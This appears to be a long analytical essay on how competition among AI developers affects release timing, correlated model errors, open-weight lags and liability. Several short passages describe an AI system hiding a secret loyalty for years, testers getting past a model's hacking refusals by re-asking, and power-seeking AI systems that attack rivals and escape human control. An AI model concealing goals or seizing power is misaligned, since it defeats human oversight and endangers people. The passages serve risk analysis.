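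These results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm with half of the market pays half of the liability. That is reasonable if harm grows with the number of users, but a single criminal who uses a model to make a weapon could cost a developer with half of the market as much as one with all of it. If each firm had to pay the full L, two firms with independent risks that released together would earn −0.08 each, and the fear of missing out would disappear. With identical risks, only one of the two would release early.

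### Similar systems and early leads

An early lead is valuable only if the rival later has a safe system to sell. If the rival's system is unsafe, a firm with a safe one gets the whole market even if it waited. Two systems built the same way are more likely to both be safe, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. In the example, both are safe 36% of the time if their risks are independent and 60% of the time if their risks are identical. Once the correlation between the risks, ρ, passes about 0.58, releasing now becomes the only stable outcome.

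The size of the lead matters as well. With the other values unchanged, the outcome depends on k as follows:

| Stable outcome | Identical risks | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | k below 67% | k below 78% |
| Either both test or both release | 67% to 83% | Above 78% |
| Both release now | Above 83% | Never |

AI developers use similar designs and training data and learn from each other's published work, so their risks are probably correlated, though nobody has measured how strongly. In this model, copying encourages a rush by making systems more alike, but it also makes rushing less worthwhile by shortening the time that a leader stays ahead.

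### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release a system. If two firms' systems are alike, each firm can learn about the safety of its own from the other's release without taking the risk itself, so each may wait for the other to release first.

Suppose λ is 0.6, L is 1, the risks are identical, the test catches 75% of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market. If both firms release now, each earns 0.10. But a firm whose rival releases now earns 0.16 by waiting, because it learns for certain from the rival's release whether its own system is safe and loses little by coming second. A firm that releases alone earns 0.04, less than the 0.07 it would earn if both waited. So both wait, and each earns 0.07 instead of the 0.10 it would earn if both released now.

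Firms can wait too long to release even if their systems have nothing in common. According to Choi and colleagues, a firm may hold back, hoping that its rival's system will fail and leave it the whole market. By contrast, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models quality as improving with development time and finds that competing firms release earlier than is best for society.

"Too long" here means longer than is best for the firms' combined profits. In this example, society would gain from early release only if the harm an unsafe system did in a period were less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a safe one. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is best off if neither firm releases early. In that case, the firms' hesitation may protect everyone else even though it reduces their profits.

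Whether competition makes firms release too early or too late depends partly on how dangerous they think their systems are. In an example with a liability of 1, equal weight on both periods and a first-mover share of 75%, releasing now makes the most money, even for firms that cooperate, when the chance that a system is unsafe is below 50%. From 50% to 60%, competition can cause a rush that lowers their profits, and from 60% to 73% it can make them wait too long. Above 73%, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

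Better testing can turn a sensible early release into a race to the bottom without changing what either firm does. In the first example with identical risks, suppose each firm's test catches 80% of unsafe systems. The firms test separately, so if their systems are unsafe, there is a 36% chance that at least one passes. Testing first would earn each firm 0.16, less than the 0.20 from releasing now, so the two would also choose early release if they decided together. With perfect tests, both would be better off waiting, but they still release early.

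### From two firms to many

The model can show how having a rival changes when a firm releases, and which conditions make a rush more likely, but not whether ten developers would hurry more than three. That depends heavily on how one assumes the market divides between the first developer to release and the many that follow.

Suppose all developers have identical risks and perfect tests, with λ at 0.4 and L at 2 as before. They all plan to test first, but one considers releasing without testing. The table gives its gain from releasing alone under two assumptions, both of which match the original model when there are two firms.

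| Developers | First to release always keeps 90% of the market | First to release gets nine times as much as each latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.31 | −0.04 |

If the first developer to release keeps 90% of the market however many rivals follow, more competition makes it much harder for developers to wait. If the latecomers together take more of the market as their number grows, the temptation to release early is strongest with about four developers. With twenty, the first would keep only 32% of the market, which isn't enough to justify the risk.

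Having more developers also gives each one more chances to learn from another's release, and so a stronger reason to let someone else go first. But one impatient developer can start the rush to release. The two-firm model can't show which effect is stronger. It also assumes equal firms and leaves out spending on safety, so it doesn't cover competition between a fringe developer with little to lose and a cautious leader.

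### Hurried work in structural biology

It's hard to measure how much rivalry hurries AI developers, because nobody can observe how safe a model would have been after three more months of testing. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where speed and quality are easier to see. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks every structure with the same software.

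Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured speed as the time between X-raying a protein crystal and depositing its structure. Their quality index combined three measures, none of which depends on how interesting the protein is: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the structure fitted data that the scientists had set aside for checking, and how many of its angles were physically unlikely.

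Competition was harder to measure because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, and the archive records only races that actually happened. Important proteins should attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They based these predictions on facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They mainly compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations.

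Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without rushing. Controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia whose mission was to map many kinds of protein. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and cared less about being first. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should have fallen as much for the consortia's important proteins as it did for those of ordinary laboratories. It fell less, and the consortia spent more time on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less.

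| Comparison | Chance of a race | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important and less important proteins, ordinary laboratories | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% | 2.5 months less (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in the consortia | Not estimated | Over 4 months less (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Effect of the extra competition over human proteins | 3.3 percentage points higher | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

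The evidence that competition lowers quality is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up work. When Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist, quality was still about half a standard deviation lower for important proteins, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. Their measure of time also leaves out the months that scientists spend growing crystals. However, in a survey experiment, researchers in several fields answered questions about projects with randomly varied levels of competition, and those who faced more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

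This is good evidence that people cut corners when they fear that somebody will beat them, even without a huge prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. If a small loss of credit is enough to make scientists rush, billions of dollars in sales could plausibly do the same to AI developers. The most valuable capabilities might then get the least careful testing, because they would attract the most rivals.

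But an AI developer has more to lose from a bad release than a biologist does, because a model that deletes customers' files may drive those customers away, while an imprecise protein structure rarely leads to a lawsuit. The study also compares projects that are more or less likely to have any rival at all, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a sixth developer to a market of five. And quality in the archive means precision, which isn't the same as safety.

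Biologists could also repair most of the damage, because later teams usually produced better versions of important structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, but few outsiders were hurt in the meantime.

### Does early release teach enough to justify its risk?

One defence of early release is that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. Economists disagree about how much weight this deserves. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first and faster later, as it learns about the dangers. They also reach the seemingly paradoxical result that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more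 slowly. A plausible explanation is that when there is more to lose from a mistake, it is worth taking longer to find out whether one is making it.

Gans (2024; not the Gan of the takeoff model above), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge about harms arrives with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through real use. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a system's harm in a given period is 50% if half of the economy adopts it and zero if nobody does. According to the summary of this argument in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a pause makes sense only if people can learn something during it.

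Whether a government should delay adopting AI depends on what it can learn by waiting. Suppose it faces the same odds as in the single-firm example, with a gain to society of 1 per period if AI is safe and a net loss of 2 if it isn't. Full adoption now is again worth 0.4, because it reveals any harm in time for the second period. If waiting teaches nothing, the alternative is never to adopt, which is worth 0. If perfect laboratory tests are available, waiting is worth 0.6.

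The disagreement is largely about facts. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a product behaves the same way in use as it did in the test, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can measure whether a chatbot answers homework questions correctly, but not whether a generation of students with chatbots will stop studying. A developer can learn a lot about a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into computers, by asking experts to try it before release.

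People may also learn less from real use than Gans assumes. In the model, full adoption of a harmful system always exposes the harm before the next decision. If adoption exposed the harm only half the time, the expected gain from immediate adoption in the example would fall from 0.4 to zero. Slow, rare or hidden harms could easily be that hard to notice. For example, an AI system with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly for years.

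Reversibility matters just as much. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should become more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want some adoption in order to learn. With the same gain and loss as before, Gans's assumptions give these results:

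| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

At 25% and 35%, the best plan is to release to some users first and to everyone later if no harm appears. This is close to the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, though for a different reason. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The case for learning by doing is much weaker for a disaster that society couldn't recover from, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson.

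These recommendations are for a government that controls how quickly everyone adopts AI. Competing developers choose release dates to win customers, and any learning is a by-product. If their systems have identical risks, they learn nothing from a second early release that they didn't learn from the first. A limited trial by one developer would then be enough, but the others would have to hold back while that developer gained users, which is difficult because they fear missing out.

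Learning about a harm is also less useful if there is nothing safer to switch to. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry kept those designs. Gans recommends public funding for AI designs that the market neglects. In the two-firm model, a variety of designs would also make the developers' risks less correlated, which weakens the incentive to rush. More developers would provide neither benefit if they copied the leader's methods.

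## How the risks of separate developers add up

A single developer's mistake can be enough to cause some harms. If one company publishes a model that can help people build a biological weapon, the other companies' caution does little to prevent an attack. Other harms depend on how many people rely on the same model. If every hospital in a country uses one developer's model to read scans and that model starts missing tumours, all the hospitals miss them at once. Adding developers makes a dangerous release more likely, but it can keep one model's faults from reaching every hospital.

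### One mistaken release is enough

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits began to breed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone.

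Suppose that n developers could each release a dangerous model, and that each wrongly judges it safe with probability p. If they judge independently, all of them get it right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 14% for 3 developers, 40% for 10 and 91% for the 47 that the OECD counted.

In this model, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, even though no developer is greedy or biased. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

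The value of p depends on how bad the release would be. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. Many developers will therefore mistake a slightly harmful release for a beneficial one, but very few will make that mistake about a terrible one. The table gives harm in standard deviations of that error.

| True harm of the release | Chance that one developer misjudges it | At least one of 3 | At least one of 10 | At least one of 47 |
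|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 82% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7% | 21% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 6% |

So the curse mostly leads to releases where the decision was a close call. But it leads to disasters when developers' estimates are very noisy, which is a real possibility for a technology that nobody has used before.

Commercial pressure increases this risk. If profit leads each developer to release models with estimated values as low as −0.5, the chance that at least one of three developers makes the mistake in the first row rises from 40% to 67%.

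Developers that understand the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before they release anything. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common and errors in estimating their value are as large as the usual differences in value. A lone developer should release whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. With two developers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. But this works only if every developer does it, because one that raises its threshold alone loses sales without preventing the others from releasing.

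A majority vote among those able to act would remove most of the problem, because it replaces the highest estimate with the middle one. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. But agreements have their own version of the curse. If a pause needs the consent of ten developers and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it.

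One objection is that people who acted alone have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the successes may be more memorable, and that past societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful counterweight. AI developers don't seem too reluctant to release products, so the reply offers little reassurance about developers who act alone.

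### Developers that judge alike and developers that lag

The 91% figure for 47 developers is far too high for most dangerous models, because it assumes that all 47 could build one and that each decides independently.

Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they often reach the same verdict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Suppose all developers reach one shared verdict half of the time and judge separately the other half. With p still at 5%, the chance of a mistaken release is 10% for 3 developers, 23% for 10 and 48% for 47. If they always agreed, it would be 5% regardless of the number of developers. Correlation therefore reduces this risk, but it also gives developers a reason to release early, as in the model by Choi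 and colleagues.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If three leaders each have a 2% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 6%. Adding a careless developer with a 30% chance raises the total to 34%. Knowing who the least careful developer is and whether it can build the dangerous system is much more informative than knowing how many developers there are.

Most fringe developers can't, at least at first. The best evidence on how long they take to catch up comes from open-weight models, which mostly trail the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American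 one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is usually wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI also lists estimates by date in *Open-weight models*.

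| Source and subject | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, general capability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI, hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
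| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on new problems.

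Even within hacking, the ranking of models changes from test to test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks.

Open-weight models may barely lag closed ones in some dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

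### What a lag is worth

A lag between closed models and downloadable ones gives people time to prepare. If the leading developers' models can find security holes months before anyone can download a model that does the same, software companies can use the closed models to find and fix the holes first. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining holes each month, 52% are still open after four months and 32% after seven. Halving a seven-month lag would leave 57% open instead of 32%.

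In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, equally capable open-weight models would be on the internet between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat those jumps so quickly.

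Preparation can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn those published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For those security holes, the time that matters is between when Mozilla publishes a fix and when users install it, which is much shorter than the months between models.

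People also disagree about how well defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic of open releases calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both could be right, since a large software company can send a fix to every customer, but a hospital with old equipment may be unable to install it.

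A long lag has a cost too, because it leaves the leader without an equal. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with AI systems that seek power. The first system to appear attacks its rivals as soon as it can, and a rival survives if it has its defences ready by then. The first system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose a leader's attack takes 60 days to prepare and a rival's defence takes 30. If the rival appears 20 days after the leader, its defence is ready on day 50 and it survives. If it appears 40 days after, its defence would not be ready until day 70, which is too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more AGI projects to mean shorter lags. So adding developers near the frontier protects against a dominant leader but shortens the warning before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

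### Why nobody can take back published weights

When a developer finds that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can ban their accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. All of these require control over the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to a private machine, where the developer can't see what the model is doing or switch it off.

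Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably prevent misuse, because people with the weights can often train the refusals away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives priority to methods that make a model unlearn dangerous abilities before release. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals without retraining it, by asking again a few times. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 at DeepSeek's own prices, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models.

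The unilateralist's curse grows over time when a release can't be reversed. Suppose five developers can each publish a certain dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that the weights are public is about 10% after one year and 40% after five, because weights published in any year stay public. If developers could withdraw the model within weeks, each mistake would do harm only until then. Since they can't, five developers over five years are as risky as 25 developers over one year.

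Permanence is also one reason open-weight models are valuable. A company that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer, and no developer can change the model or take it away. That protects users from a powerful supplier, but those users include criminals.

Trailing developers sometimes take precautions before release. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights to finish safety work and first gave access to selected security partners. But by mid-October, about two months after the announcement, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking.

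### When many people depend on the same model

Now suppose that the danger is a fault in a model that many people use, such as the one that reads hospital scans. What matters is the average loss across all users and how much it can vary. Let each model's loss have variance σ², let the losses of any two models have correlation ρ, and let n models have equal shares of the users. Each model contributes σ²/n² to the variance of the average, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models contributes ρσ²/n². The total is

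σ²[1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

The 1/n part shrinks as developers join, but the ρ part doesn't. The table gives the variance as a fraction of what it would be with a single model.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 47 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

With ρ at 0.6, ten models spread the risk about as well as 1.6 independent ones would, and 47 do hardly any better.

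When market shares are unequal, the HHI replaces 1/n in the formula. The earlier estimates from business spending put the effective number of developers at about 3.5 in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026. If the models' faults were independent, this drop would raise the variance from 0.29σ² to 0.40σ². At a correlation of 0.6, the variance would rise only from 0.71σ² to 0.76σ². Market share doesn't affect risk in this way under the unilateralist's curse, because a capable developer with 1% of the market can do as much damage as the leader.

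Spreading users over more models doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each hospital model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. With one model, there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails together. With ten independent models, there is a 9.6% chance that some hospitals fail, but it is practically impossible for all of them to fail at once. The expected share of failing hospitals is 1% either way.

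Using separate models reduces harm by avoiding days when every hospital's model fails at once. One such day is worse than ten days when a tenth of hospitals are affected, because patients can go elsewhere when only one hospital in ten has a problem. If harm grows with the square of the share of hospitals affected, ten models that fail independently reduce expected harm by 89% compared with one shared model. If the correlation between their failures is 0.6, the reduction is only 36%.

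### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more possible answers to each question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

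After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. If that continues, spreading work across the models people most want to use will give the least protection against shared mistakes.

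Models from different developers also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

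*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many flaws the models share, because some of it comes from events nobody could foresee. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters and found none, but the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

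Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a related objection to this whole line of research in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs became slightly less alike than chance would predict.

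But researchers can only learn which questions are hard for models by seeing which ones models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look difficult, and the method will attribute the shared errors to that difficulty. Jo and colleagues found this when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, which seemed unrelated to one another. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't yet distinguish models that are really independent from models so alike that the method misses their similarity.

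The answer matters for policy because training on different data might remove a blind spot that comes from shared data, but it wouldn't make a hard question easier. Either way, a patient with a rare disease that every model misdiagnoses gains little from a second opinion from another developer's model.

### Better advice that leads to worse decisions

Shared models can do harm even when nothing fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

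If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use their own recruiters instead, the second firm's recruiter may spot a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked. That independent opinion can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

For example, suppose that there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With one of the standard models of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, the expected value of each firm's hire is as follows, with firm A's first:

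| | B uses its recruiters | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its recruiters** | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.38 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 6.38, 6.14 | 6.18, 6.18 |

Each firm hires better employees by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it and end up with slightly worse employees than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters will have this effect, however good the recruiters are. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that the second firm to hire does better if the first used a less accurate ranking.

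The loss in the example is only about 0.5%, and a much better algorithm would remove it. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, each firm could expect 6.35. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a hiring market can lose through shared advice and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

The risk may be greater for individual applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants as unsuitable too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low can't avoid the error by applying to a firm that uses another developer's model.

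### Harms that need one failure and harms that need many

Having more developers increases the danger when one developer's mistake is enough to cause the whole harm, whatever its market share. The clearest case is publishing a model that helps people build weapons or break into computers, because attackers need only one copy. Thieves trying to steal a frontier model's weights also need to succeed against only one developer.

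Having more developers reduces the danger when the harm depends on how many people use the same faulty model at once, as with outages, wrong medical advice and unfair rejections by employers. The benefit is large for outages if developers run their models on separate computers, since one company's failure then needn't affect the others. It is probably much smaller for bad advice, because the measurements suggest that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

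AI systems that escape human control could belong in either group. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system dominated, there would be a 10% chance that it shared those values, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would share them. They tentatively prefer the large population, though they worry that people could be killed or injured in a long conflict between the systems.

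If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, but only a one in ten billion chance that all of them do. Ten systems are much safer than one if a single friendly system can protect people from the rest, but much more dangerous if a single hostile system can destroy everything. If the developers all copied the same training methods, the ten systems would probably succeed or fail together, so having ten would make little difference.

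## How thin profits and limited liability affect risk-taking

A developer that causes more harm than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. Its shareholders lose their investment, but limited liability protects their other property. A company with little to lose therefore has little reason to avoid a disaster. Competition can leave developers smaller and less profitable, so it could make them more reckless even if none of them is racing to be first.

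### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any harm larger than its assets as if it equaled its assets.

Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. If the developer can pay for the harm in full, the precaution lowers its expected liability by $10 million, so it takes the precaution. A developer with assets of $50 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $0.5 million and it doesn't take it. A developer needs assets of at least $500 million before the precaution pays for itself.

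A judgment-proof company also starts projects it shouldn't. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $20 million, but the developer with $50 million expects to pay only $1 million of it. It would go ahead with a project that earned it $3 million and cost other people $19 million. The developer has little reason to buy insurance, because a fair premium for full cover would be $20 million, and $19 million of that would go to victims it could otherwise leave unpaid.

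These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would remove the developer's whole liability instead of half of it. Shavell found that this reduces the problem. In the example, the precaution becomes worthwhile at assets of $250 million, but the developer with $50 million still wouldn't take it.

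Breaking up a large developer can therefore increase risk both by creating more developers that could cause harm and by leaving each with less to lose. Suppose a court splits a developer with $2 billion into nine, each with about $220 million and its own model. Under either rule, none of the nine would take the precaution. The chance that at least one of them causes the harm would be 17%, compared with 1% for the original developer. If all nine still took the precaution, the chance would be 9%, so each effect accounts for about half of the increase.

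Companies can also arrange to have little to lose. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) describe New York taxi owners who put two or three cars in each of many separate companies and borrowed heavily against their taxi licences. When a taxi hit someone, the lender had first claim on the licence, so little remained for the victim.

In their example, an owner has a $300 licence and $200 in earnings, and faces a 20% chance of an accident that would do $1,000 of damage. Effort that costs the owner $18 would halve that chance. If the owner has borrowed only against the licence, the $200 is still at stake, so the effort saves the owner $20 on average and is worth making. If the owner also borrows against the $200 and spends the money, an accident costs the owner nothing, so the owner has no financial reason to make the effort.

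### Oil wells, tankers and carcinogens

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees, to make it. The company's plant contaminated the air and the James River, and US regulators fined the company $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the company was worth $32 by then.

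The best evidence that such cases are part of a pattern comes from Texas. An oil company is supposed to seal its wells when they run dry, but a bankrupt company leaves them for the state to seal, and unsealed wells can pollute groundwater. A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond, a kind of insurance that pays if the operator doesn't. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), the bond's price depended on the company's finances and safety record. A company that had been counting on bankruptcy now had to pay for its risks in advance.

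*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this change to measure how much the prospect of bankruptcy had mattered. The rule applied to each company from its next licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had a bond with that of similar companies that didn't yet need one. The following figures are from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, except for the large firms' violations, which come from the American Economic Association's account.

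| Outcome | Smaller firms | Largest fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving the industry in a year | Rose from 16.5% to 28.3% (smallest fifth) | Hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Unsealed wells abandoned per lease by firms that left | Fell from 0.089 to 0.029 (smallest 80%) | Fell from 0.017 to 0.010, which could be chance |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Fell by 33% (smallest 80%) | No clear change |

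Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes out of control, fell by 69% across Texas. Some of that decline might have happened without the new rule, but Boomhower still found a 51% decline after subtracting the change in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no new rule. The blowout records don't reliably identify the operator, so it's unclear whether small firms were responsible for the improvement.

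This is strong evidence that small firms had been ignoring costs they expected others to pay. But many of these firms were tiny. A fifth of Texas operators earned less than about $27,000 a year, and sealing one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A developer with 1% of the AI market is much richer, though it could also cause greater harm.

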